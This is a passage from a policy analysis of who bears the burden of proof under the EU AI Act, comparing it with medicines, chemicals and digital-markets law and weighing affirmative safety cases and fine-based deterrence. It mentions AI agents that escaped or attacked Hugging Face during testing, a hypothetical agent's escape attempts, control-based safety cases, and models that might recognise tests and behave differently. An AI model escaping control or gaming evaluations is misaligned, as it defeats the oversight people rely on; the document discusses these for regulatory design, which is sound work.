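This will matter in any case against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The break-ins all happened before 2 August, so the Commission could safely base a fine on them only if the companies' assessments were still inadequate after that date. It could also fine either company for a misleading answer to its questions about the break-ins, because it sent those questions after its powers began.

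## Must the developer prove a model safe, or the Commission prove it dangerous?

The Commission has to prove a breach before it can fine a provider. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, however, said on 14 September 2026 that companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens if they want to operate in the EU, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider at some steps, but not when the provider releases a model or when the Commission wants it to make a model safer.

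The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A duty to supply evidence is different. A provider may have to hand over hundreds of pages of test results and still be free to sell its model if the results don't show whether it is safe.

| Step | Who must show what | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification above 10^25 operations | The provider: that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The model stays in the systemic-risk class |
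| Designation below that threshold | The Commission: that the model fits the criteria in Annex XIII | None stated | The model stays out of the class |
| Compliance by a route other than the Code or a harmonised standard | The provider: that its own methods are adequate | "Adequate means", as the Commission assesses them | The provider may be in breach but can keep selling |
| Release | Nobody has to persuade the Commission | The provider's own judgement, after a state-of-the-art evaluation | The provider can release the model |
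| Mitigation | The Commission: that its evaluation of the model gives grounds for concern | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | The Commission can't request mitigation |
| Market removal | The Commission: that removal is needed | "Necessary and appropriate" | The model probably stays on sale |
| Interim measures | The Commission: that the matter is urgent and the provider appears to have broken the Act | First-look (prima facie) finding | The model stays on sale |
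| Fines | The Commission: that the provider broke a rule intentionally or negligently | Proof that satisfies a court | No fine |

### Where doubt counts against the provider

The provider most clearly bears the burden of proof at classification. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, if the provider of a model above the threshold can't show that the model is free of systemic risk, the Commission "shall reject" its arguments, without having to show that the model is dangerous. But rejection has limited consequences, because the model can stay on sale and only becomes subject to the duties in Article 55.

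Articles 53(4) and 55(2) also place a burden on providers that neither adhere to the Code of Practice nor comply with a harmonised standard, which "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Neither article sets a deadline or makes a model's release depend on the result. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty, so on paper Meta, which did not sign, has more to demonstrate than OpenAI, which did. A signatory that stops following the Code may end up in Meta's position, because the articles refer to adhering to the Code, and a signature alone doesn't show that.

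Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explain why staying below a given level is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or users find a way around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must then send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

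In this process, doubt about a model's safety is supposed to weigh against releasing it. Signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out a risk. They also recognise the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection.

This comes close to affirmative safety, except that no outsider judges whether the developer has shown enough. The company sets the levels, decides whether its model has reached them, and gives the Office the report by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office can disagree with the justification, but customers may already have the model by then.

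### Where doubt counts against the Commission

For mitigation, the Commission has to prove its case, and it cannot order mitigation if the evidence is inconclusive. When a provider's answers are insufficient to establish whether it complies, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model to fill the gap.

Suppose the AI Office runs the hypothetical company's agent through 300 sessions and the agent never tries to escape. The true rate of escape attempts could still be almost 1%, but that possibility is hardly a "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission can't request extra safeguards.

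If the law instead required the company to show, with 95% confidence, that its agent tries to escape in fewer than one session in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 sessions without an attempt. With only 300 clean sessions, it could keep selling the agent under the Act but not under an affirmative safety rule.

The Commission needs a concern, which is less than proof that a model is dangerous, and EU courts allow authorities to act under scientific uncertainty. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the General Court upheld an EU ban on using an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not established that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court held that the authorities did not have to wait for full proof, but that a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. If the courts treat AI models in the same way, the Commission could remove a model from the market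 on a well-founded suspicion, but it would have to produce the evidence for that suspicion.

The rule is stricter for fines. In *E.ON Energie* (2012), a competition case, the Court of Justice confirmed that a company gets the benefit of any doubt the judges still have. The European Commission's procedural regulation is consistent with this, since a provider "may" answer the preliminary findings but doesn't have to.

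### Can the Commission fine a provider that can't justify itself?

There is a good argument that the provider carries more of the burden than the table suggests. Article 55, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks. That duty arises before anyone has shown that a risk is real. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider either for breaking the Act or for ignoring a measure it requested. It could therefore fine a provider for a poor risk assessment even if the model turned out to be harmless.

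The rules of evidence help the Commission here too. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), another competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence may require an explanation from the other, and that without one the point can count as proved. If the Commission points out that a provider's file contains no test for loss of control, and the provider can't explain how it concluded that the risk was acceptable, the provider will probably lose, even if nobody has shown that its model ever tried to escape human control. If the provider does not adhere to the Code, the Commission could also argue that failing to "demonstrate" adequate means of compliance is itself a breach of Article 55(2).

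This reading is right about fines. A provider must give the Commission a full set of documents and be able to defend the reasoning in them. The Commission can fine a provider even if its model isn't dangerous, though Christoph and others can give the opposite impression by describing its powers as a ladder with fines near the top.

But the reading works best against careless companies. A provider might run 300 realistic sessions, find no attempts, write down its reasons and release the agent. If the AI Office suspects that the sessions were too easy, it has to show that the assessment fell short of the state of the art and that a careful company would have known before it can fine the provider. The harder a risk is to measure, the more easily two competent teams can disagree about it, and the less likely it is that either was negligent.

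A fine also doesn't change the model. The provider can pay it and keep selling, and on the narrow reading of Article 93 the Commission can't order a better assessment. If the Commission restricted the model until the provider had done one, a court would ask what harm the restriction was meant to prevent, so the Commission would still have to address whether the model is dangerous.

The provider is responsible for the quality of its process and reasoning, but the Commission must establish grounds for concern about the model before it can require the provider to make it safer. A diligent provider therefore gets the benefit of the doubt even when nobody fully understands its model.

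### Medicines

Other EU laws deal with the same uncertainty differently. With medicines, the usual comparison, a company can't sell a new product until the authorities are satisfied. Europe adopted its first common rules on this in 1965, after thalidomide, a sedative many women took in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

A company seeking EU-wide approval for a medicine submits results from laboratory studies and human trials to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's expert committee gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. Under the EU's 2004 regulation on medicines, the Commission must refuse if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. The agency doesn't have to show that the medicine is harmful, so ambiguous trial results can lead to refusal.

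Proving a medicine safe and effective before it is sold is expensive. Wouters and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA*, put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at about $1 billion, including failed candidates and the cost of capital. That figure includes some research that companies would have to do even without a regulator. The European Medicines Agency then has up to 210 days for its assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and patients who could have benefited have to wait.

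Authorisation can be faster when necessary. BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine received a conditional authorisation on 21 December 2020, about three weeks after the formal application, because the agency had been reviewing data since October as they arrived. A conditional authorisation lets a company sell an urgently needed medicine on less complete evidence, provided the company finishes the studies afterwards.

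The burden also changes once a medicine is on sale. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the General Court held that an authority that wants to withdraw an authorisation has to justify doing so. The authority needs solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts, but it doesn't have to resolve them. The Commission would need something similar to take an AI model off the market. The large difference between the two regimes is that a medicines company must persuade a regulator before the first sale.

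### Chemicals

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, known as REACH, puts the burden of proof on the maker without requiring a full review. Its principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide information on its properties. From ten tonnes, it must also submit a chemical safety report showing how people can use the substance safely.

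The agency then has three weeks to check that the file is complete, but does not judge the quality of the data at this stage. If the company hears nothing in that time, it can start. The agency later checks some files in depth, and must eventually cover at least a fifth of them. Most of the files it has picked were missing important information, although it picks files it suspects have gaps.

The EU can require an authorisation for the most worrying substances, such as some that cause cancer. An applicant must then show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The authorities must show that any other substance poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it.

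Registration cost less than medicines approval, but the first round alone cost companies more than €2 billion, and some of the tests use animals. Registration gave the authorities files on more than 20,000 substances, many of which nobody had documented properly before.

The AI Act is closer to REACH than to medicines law, because under both the AI Act and REACH the company writes the assessment and the authority reads it later, if at all. But an unregistered chemical can't legally be sold, whereas a provider that releases a general-purpose model without a risk assessment breaches its own duties, and nothing in Chapter V makes the model itself an illegal product. The record of REACH is also a warning for the Code's safety reports, because companies that must file evidence will file something, but its quality depends on whether they expect anyone to read it closely.

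### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It is the most useful comparison because the Commission enforces it against some of the same companies and it has no approval step. However, it aims to keep markets open and does not address physical safety.

Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance. Within six months of its designation, a company has to send the Commission a detailed report on what it has changed, and publish a summary. The AI Act takes its classification procedure almost word for word from this law, including the "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that a company needs to escape a presumption, but it leaves out the general duty to demonstrate compliance.

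A duty to demonstrate compliance matters in practice when a company defends its conduct. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Apple argued that it needed some of its restrictions, and the Commission found that Apple had not shown they were necessary and proportionate. The Commission still had to investigate for more than a year to establish what Apple was doing, but it did not have to disprove every justification Apple offered.

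This approach also has drawbacks. In June 2024 Apple said that it would hold back new AI features in the EU because of the law. Apple had an interest in blaming the rules, but European users did wait longer. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI safety, because it would depend on predictions, such as whether an agent will try to escape next month, rather than on facts anyone can check, such as whether an app store allows a certain link.

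### The case for making developers show safety

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a strict version of affirmative safety, which would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer presents evidence of safety. Miotti and Wasil thought companies' voluntary policies left the burden of proof in the wrong place, and contrasted them with nuclear regulation. By their account, a company that wants to build a reactor in the United States must show a less than 0.1% chance of raising cancer risks nearby.

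The American goal, which dates from 1986, is a little different. Under it, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes, and regulators use it to guide policy, not to decide individual licences. The comparison still helps their case, because the American regulator has publicly stated how much risk is too much, while the AI Act contains no such number.

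*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer would have to present. The regulator would set risk thresholds, and the developer would argue that its activities keep risks below them. The evidence could be technical, drawn from the model's behaviour, internal workings or training, or operational, such as good information security or an emergency plan.

Many supporters want this in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) described four kinds of argument that a developer might make in one:

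- the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe;
- the controls around it would prevent one;
- the model can be trusted even though it is capable;
- other AI systems with a good record judge it to be safe.

The first argument might be enough for an ordinary chatbot. But the hypothetical company's agent has already escaped once, so the company would have to rely on its controls. It might claim that the agent can't reach an outside system without a person's approval, that testers failed to get round this in a stated number of attempts, and that monitoring would catch an escape within minutes. The regulator can then challenge each claim. For example, if the approvers click "yes" to everything, the argument fails, however good the test results are.

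Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would also have developers make the safety case, but only alongside government bodies able to check it. They hope this would encourage companies to release models in phases. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI with aviation, criticises AI governance for assuming that a deployment is valid "until something goes wrong". It recommends that whoever writes a governance document specify at the time of writing which evidence will show compliance. The Commission could easily do this now in its guidance on the Code's safety reports.

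The best argument for affirmative safety is that the developer is better placed than the Commission to find out whether a model is dangerous. The developer has the model, the engineers who trained it, and months of experience with it. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, and the Commission has to adopt a formal decision to get access. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, it makes sense to have the developer find out, since it can do so most cheaply and earns money from the model.

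### Support in 2026

After the summer's break-ins, parts of this case entered ordinary politics. On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement in which the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed principles for AI laws that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*).

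Neither amounts to affirmative safety. A law can require testing without saying who loses if the results are inconclusive, and this is roughly what Article 55 does now.

The Commission's own scientific advisers and ethics group used stronger language in a joint statement of 16 November, calling safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment", according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. They would let low-risk uses move faster and demand stronger testing for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

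An EU approval requirement would go much further than the rules in most other places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. It found that none of the others imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China.

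### Objections to approval before release

**Nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe.** No test can establish that a model will never help with a biological attack. Showing that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one session in a million would take about 3 million sessions without misbehaviour, and a capable model might recognise the tests and behave differently. A law that required developers to prove safety would therefore amount to a ban.

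Supporters of affirmative safety can reply that the same ignorance exists today, and that the law now allows release despite it. They also don't ask for certainty. Medicines regulators accept known side effects when the benefits are larger, and a safety case can rest on controls as well as test results. This reply works for models with limited capabilities or strong controls. For a very capable agent with free access to the internet, the critics may well be right that no developer could pass. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that is a flaw in the rule or a reason to hold back such an agent.

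Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubted in *An FDA for AI?* that the US Food and Drug Administration's approach would fit frontier AI if applied simplistically. A pill stays the same after approval, but companies retrain AI models, connect them to new tools and let others build on them. Many possible harms from AI are also so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability, whereas drug trials measure known outcomes in known patients.

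Under medicines law, companies notify regulators of small changes to a product and need approval for large ones. The Code already has a similar rule. A signatory that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier justification must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version. Unfamiliar harms are a harder problem, because an approval process could easily end up testing for the dangers that are easy to measure instead.

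Approval at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and some were running on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

For this reason, Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposed two gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines approval under US constitutional law, also calls for a safety case before development begins. The EU would struggle to copy this, because most training happens outside its territory and Chapter V is tied to the European market.

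**The regulator couldn't cope.** Hadfield and Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments lack the skills and speed to regulate AI directly and should license private regulators to do it. The AI Office's staff numbers give this objection some force in Europe. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about five to 15 providers, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years.

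Salvador replies that the Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices mostly do one narrow job, such as spotting tumours on scans, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose models. Salvador also lists several steps that governments should take before they apply approval to frontier models. A better reply is that reading a company's safety case takes fewer people than building a test from nothing, so affirmative safety could save the Office work. That is true only if the Office reads critically, and REACH shows how easily an authority falls behind.

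Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing AI models would concentrate AI in a few firms. If most products then depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all at once. They also thought licensing would not stop people from building powerful models, because training gets cheaper and some people would ignore the rules.

A high threshold answers part of this objection, since a start-up that trains small models would never need approval. It doesn't help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, where a year's wait would hurt a firm with one product much more than it would hurt Google. The point about falling costs applies to every rule on frontier models, including the EU's existing ones. An approval requirement would probably delay dangerous capabilities more than it would prevent them, but the delay would be useful if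 defenders used the time.

**Many products in other industries do not need prior approval.** Manufacturers in the EU sell most machinery and many toys on their own declaration that the product meets the rules, and only some chemicals need an authorisation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a score to decide whether a company may use an AI system for a particular purpose, therefore overstates its case when it claims that "every other safety-critical technology" falls under a certification regime. The record of other industries supports requiring evidence from the maker, but supports prior approval only for some products.

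*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also criticises the Act's detailed procedural rules on governance and oversight. Affirmative safety needn't add to them, because a regulator can set the level of acceptable risk and let the company decide how to show that it stays below that level.

### Moving only part of the burden

The EU could shift the burden of proof for mitigation to providers without creating an approval procedure. Lawmakers would add to Article 55 a duty to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance, and let the Commission request mitigation when a provider fails to show that a systemic risk is acceptable. Providers would still release models on their own judgement, but after 300 inconclusive sessions a provider would have to produce better evidence or accept a safeguard.

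Publishing a model's weights is the best candidate for approval in advance, because no later order can retrieve the copies. It is also the kind of hard-to-reverse step that the Commission's advisers singled out. The objection about concentration is strongest here, since many smaller firms and researchers depend on open models for access to the technology. A rule limited to models with a specific and well-documented dangerous capability would cover few open models.

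A narrower change would apply only after a serious incident. A provider whose agent had escaped would have to show that its fix worked before offering the same function again. By then the risk would have been demonstrated, and whether the fix works is a narrow enough question to test. The hypothetical company could run its 3,000 sessions in a few weeks. Signatories of the Code already have grounds to update their safety reports after an incident, but they decide for themselves whether the new justification is good enough. The rule would still depend on the Commission learning of the escape, and it would not prevent the first escape.

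## Is the threat strong enough to keep developers' assessments honest?

The AI Act lets providers decide whether to release a model, so the reliability of a provider's safety assessment depends on the provider's incentive to be honest. A company that rates a dangerous model as acceptable can release it sooner and save the cost of better safeguards. The Commission's powers discourage this only if the company expects to lose more than it gains.

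### A simple calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment. Suppose a company gains G by understating a risk and loses L if the Commission sanctions it. If p is the chance that the Commission finds out and imposes the sanction in time to matter, the company can expect to lose more than it gains when p × L is greater than G.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that understating a risk gains the company €100 million.

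| Sanction | Loss (L) | Understating the risk stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of €600 million | €600 million | About 17% |
| Fine of €60 million | €60 million | No value: the company gains even if a fine is certain |
| Fine of €60 million and €1 billion in lost EU sales | €1.06 billion | About 9% |

The maximum fine for a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission would need to fine only about one in six such providers that understated the risk to make understating it unprofitable. But to impose a fine, the Commission must learn about the problem, prove it and act in time. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 60%, the overall chance of a fine is only 15%, and even the maximum fine isn't enough to deter the provider.

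The last row is a little too optimistic. A company that loses €1 billion in sales also saves the cost of serving those customers. If that cost is half the revenue, the total loss, including the €60 million fine, falls to €560 million and the threshold rises to about 18%. The row also assumes that the fine and the lost sales come together, but the Commission is much less likely to take a model off the market than to fine its provider. If the chance of the fine is 30%, it adds €18 million to the expected loss, and the chance of losing the €1 billion has to be above about 8% for the threat to be strong enough.

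The gain could also be much larger than €100 million. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. If holding back a new model costs a company a tenth of its revenue, a delay of about 110 days costs as much as the maximum fine. A company that expects a proper assessment to cause a longer delay would lose less by paying the fine.

### What the calculation leaves out

**Reputation and lawsuits.** A company that the Commission catches hiding a danger may also lose customers, investors and court cases. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by a majority of US states, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The states had accused Meta of designing features that hooked children and concealing its own research on the harm. The settlement is many times larger than any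 EU fine discussed below. But concern for reputation can also discourage honesty, because a company that keeps releasing its models late may lose customers to faster rivals.

A company that believes its own mistaken assessment isn't weighing the expected penalty for a dishonest one. The threat may still make it check its work more carefully, because the Commission can fine negligence. But the threat could also discourage testing, because the Commission can demand the results and use them against the company. Unless a company is at least as likely to be fined for not testing as for hiding a bad result, it is safer not testing.

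A fine due in three years deters a company less than one due today. If the company discounts future losses by 15% a year, a €600 million fine in three years is equivalent to about €395 million today, and the threshold rises from 17% to 25%. Fast revenue growth may partly offset the discounting by raising the maximum fine. The managers who approved the release may also have left before the fine is imposed.

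The calculation compares the provider's gain with its loss and leaves out the public's loss. Suppose a model could help someone cause €50 billion of damage, and preventing this would cost the provider €700 million. Leaving lawsuits and reputation aside, a provider that faces a fine of at most €600 million has no financial reason to spend the money. It might report the risk honestly and still do too little about it.

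### Good paperwork and weak safety

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build a mathematical model of how this can happen. The model separates auditability (how much an AI company lets others see, for example through its documents) from mitigation (how much it does to make harm less likely), two things a regulator can easily confuse. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a company meets the required level of auditability but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

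Their model has an AI company and a business customer. The company first chooses how much to disclose and how much to mitigate. The customer then decides whether to adopt the product and how closely to monitor it. If harm follows, the authorities can penalise the company only if someone has produced usable evidence.

The company has no reason to disclose more than the required minimum. Further disclosure costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so it stops exactly at the minimum. How much it mitigates then depends on this formula:

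e = (F ÷ k) × (H + Δ)

Here e is the amount of mitigation, F is the size of the penalty and k measures how quickly mitigation becomes expensive. H is the pressure from evidence from the company's own disclosures and the customer's monitoring. Δ is the pressure from independent audits, which the company can't weaken by disclosing less. If F or the sum of H and Δ is small, the company does little mitigation, however complete its paperwork.

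Customers produce less evidence when switching suppliers is hard. Evidence is useful to them mainly because they can threaten to leave or demand compensation, and a customer that has built its business around one model can't easily do either, so it monitors less. The developer then faces a lower risk of a penalty and mitigates less.

Burnat and Davidson give an example in which the chance of harm is 60% without mitigation, and eliminating that risk completely is best for society.

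| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is hard and there are no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is easier, still no audits | 27% |
| Switching is easier and there are strong independent audits | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson invented the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, but the example still shows what the result depends on. The strong audits in the last row have a value of Δ = 1, when about 0.42 would have been enough. If the penalty were half as large, Δ would have to be about 1.02. Burnat and Davidson treat Δ as an index that can exceed 1, but a chance of detection can't, so with the smaller penalty even certain detection would leave some harm. Independent checks therefore can't make up for a fine that is too small, which is also why the €60 million fine fails in the simpler calculation.

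The result also depends on the audits being independent. Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit can become a formality, since the auditor and the company may both want it to look rigorous. Such an audit adds very little to Δ.

The paper's model has one company and one round of decisions, so it leaves out competition and the reputation a company builds over time. It also assumes that everyone knows the product's risk before mitigation and that the customer can see how much mitigation the company has done, so the company has nothing to lie about. The paper is therefore good support for the claim that complete documents and weak safety can coexist, but it doesn't show when a provider would misreport a risk that only it knows about.

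Burnat and Davidson apply the distinction to the AI Act. Documents that a provider controls count towards auditability, while the regulator's own ability to evaluate models raises Δ. The Commission's information requests since August 2026 mostly count towards auditability, because the providers write the answers. An evaluation under Article 92 would count towards Δ, but none had become public by early December.

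Incident reports are a third source of pressure in the model. Their effect depends on how many incidents reach the regulator in a usable form and on what happens next, so a reporting duty adds little if companies often fail to meet it. In November, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that this source of pressure is still weak.

Liability for actual harm would put more pressure on developers even without good evidence about their conduct, but the EU has only part of such a system. The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Proving that link could be very hard for a harm such as an epidemic that a model helped someone start.

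### How quickly the Commission has acted against platforms

The European Commission has not yet fined a developer or removed a model from the market under the AI Act's rules on models, so the best evidence on p and L comes from its cases against online platforms. Most fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. The Commission publishes a dated list of these cases. The dates for Google's case under the Digital Markets Act come from the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

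| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google | 25 March 2024 | Fines of €460 million and €430 million, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |

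The four cases that ended in fines took about two years on average. That probably understates the usual time, because the table includes only finished cases. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 but reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026). Among other things, it accused Meta of not adequately assessing the risk from these advertisements. By then the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act and made 20 preliminary findings, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

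A fine doesn't immediately change the product either. X paid its €120 million fine in March 2026 while challenging the decision in court (TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026)). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising records and researchers' access to data, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X has six months to make the changes, followed by an audit (the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). The changes will come about three years after the case began.

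The TikTok Lite case was much quicker. The app, a new version of TikTok launched in Spain and France in April 2024, rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok had not given the Commission the risk assessment that the law requires before such a launch. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August it committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a replacement that would get round the withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission then closed the case without a fine.

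The Commission could act quickly because a missing report is easy to prove and because it was threatening to stop the programme at once. TikTok also had little to lose, since the programme was new and ran in only two countries. A company would fight harder to keep a model that brought in much of its income.

The AliExpress case shows that commitments don't always end a dispute. On 18 June 2025 the Commission made binding the company's commitments on matters such as advertising transparency and recommendations. The same day, it preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission fined the company for that failure 13 months later.

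### How large the fines were

The fines were large in absolute terms but far below the legal maximum. AliExpress's €550 million fine is about 0.45% of the 2025 revenue of its Chinese parent, Alibaba, which was €122 billion according to Start Magazine's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine*. The Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. Google's two fines together come to about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, or less than one day's revenue, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10% for a first infringement.

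At the same rates, an AI provider with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined between about €50 million and €90 million. That is less than the €100 million gain in the example, so understating the risk would be profitable even if a fine were certain. The comparison is rough, because AliExpress is only one part of Alibaba. A fine measured against AliExpress's own revenue would look more severe, and so might a fine on a company that sells only AI. The Commission could also punish deliberate deception more harshly than a poor assessment. But until it does, past fines give a provider good reason to expect a fine closer to €60 million than to €600 million.

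### What carries over to AI models

The same institution enforces both sets of rules through a similar procedure of information requests, formal proceedings, preliminary findings, and then commitments or a fine. The AliExpress and Temu cases are especially relevant because the Commission penalised the companies over their own risk assessments. AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). It had also overestimated how well its system detected and removed them (CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*). An AI provider that overrated its model's safeguards would make much the same mistake.

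Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's note, concludes that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful measurements to show they have assessed their risks properly. AI providers would do well to prepare for the same standard, although Chapter V is less explicit about their burden of proof.

But a marketplace is easier to check than a model. Anyone can search AliExpress for an unsafe toy, buy it and have a laboratory test it. If the company claims its system removes nearly all such toys, the Commission can count how many remain.

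The Digital Services Act also gives the Commission more ways to check and enforce compliance than the AI Act does. The largest platforms have to submit a risk assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can impose daily penalties on them until they comply. Christoph adds that the staff enforcing the Digital Services Act had years of experience from competition cases and outnumbered the AI Office's staff.

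Delay also matters more for AI. AliExpress will probably still be a marketplace in two years, so an order to improve its controls will still be useful, but an AI provider may have replaced its model several times by then. A fine would still cost it money, but an order about the old model would achieve little, and the provider would not lose the €1 billion in sales.

However, a withdrawal under the AI Act could come much faster than the platform fines did, and it would hurt a provider far more than those fines have hurt Google or Alibaba. The threat's effect depends on whether companies believe the Commission would carry it out.

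The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties normally begin four months after designation. OpenAI will then have to assess the risks of the service under that act, where the maximum fine is 6% of turnover, as well as the risks of the underlying models under the AI Act. Evidence the Commission gathers about the service could make a misleading assessment of the models easier to spot.

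### Lighter treatment for Code signatories

The prospect of fewer questions and smaller fines gives companies a reason to sign the Code of Practice, but it also weakens the threat against those that do.

In a second illustrative example, a company outside the Code faces a 20% chance of a €600 million fine if it understates a model's risk. Its expected loss is €120 million, more than the €100 million it would gain. If signing the Code lowers the chance to 15% and the fine to €450 million, the expected loss falls to about €68 million, and the company would profit on average from understating the risk.

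On the other hand, a signatory has to put its risk limits and reasoning in writing, which gives the Commission specific statements to check and makes it easier to prove that one is false. Companies that already take safety seriously may also be more willing to sign, in which case it makes sense for the Commission to spend less time on them.

Whether signing the Code makes detection more or less likely depends on whether the AI Office reads the reports closely. Several leading developers have signed, so a mistake about their models could have serious consequences. The Office could keep the Code's benefits without making detection unlikely by testing a few signatories' models each year, chosen partly at random.

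AliExpress's fine is a warning to companies that expect much credit for cooperating. The company reportedly plans to appeal, partly because it thinks the Commission ignored the company's earlier commitments and improvements. But those commitments mainly concerned other problems, so the case doesn't show how the Commission would treat an AI company that had kept its promises on the risk in question.

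### Pressure from the United States

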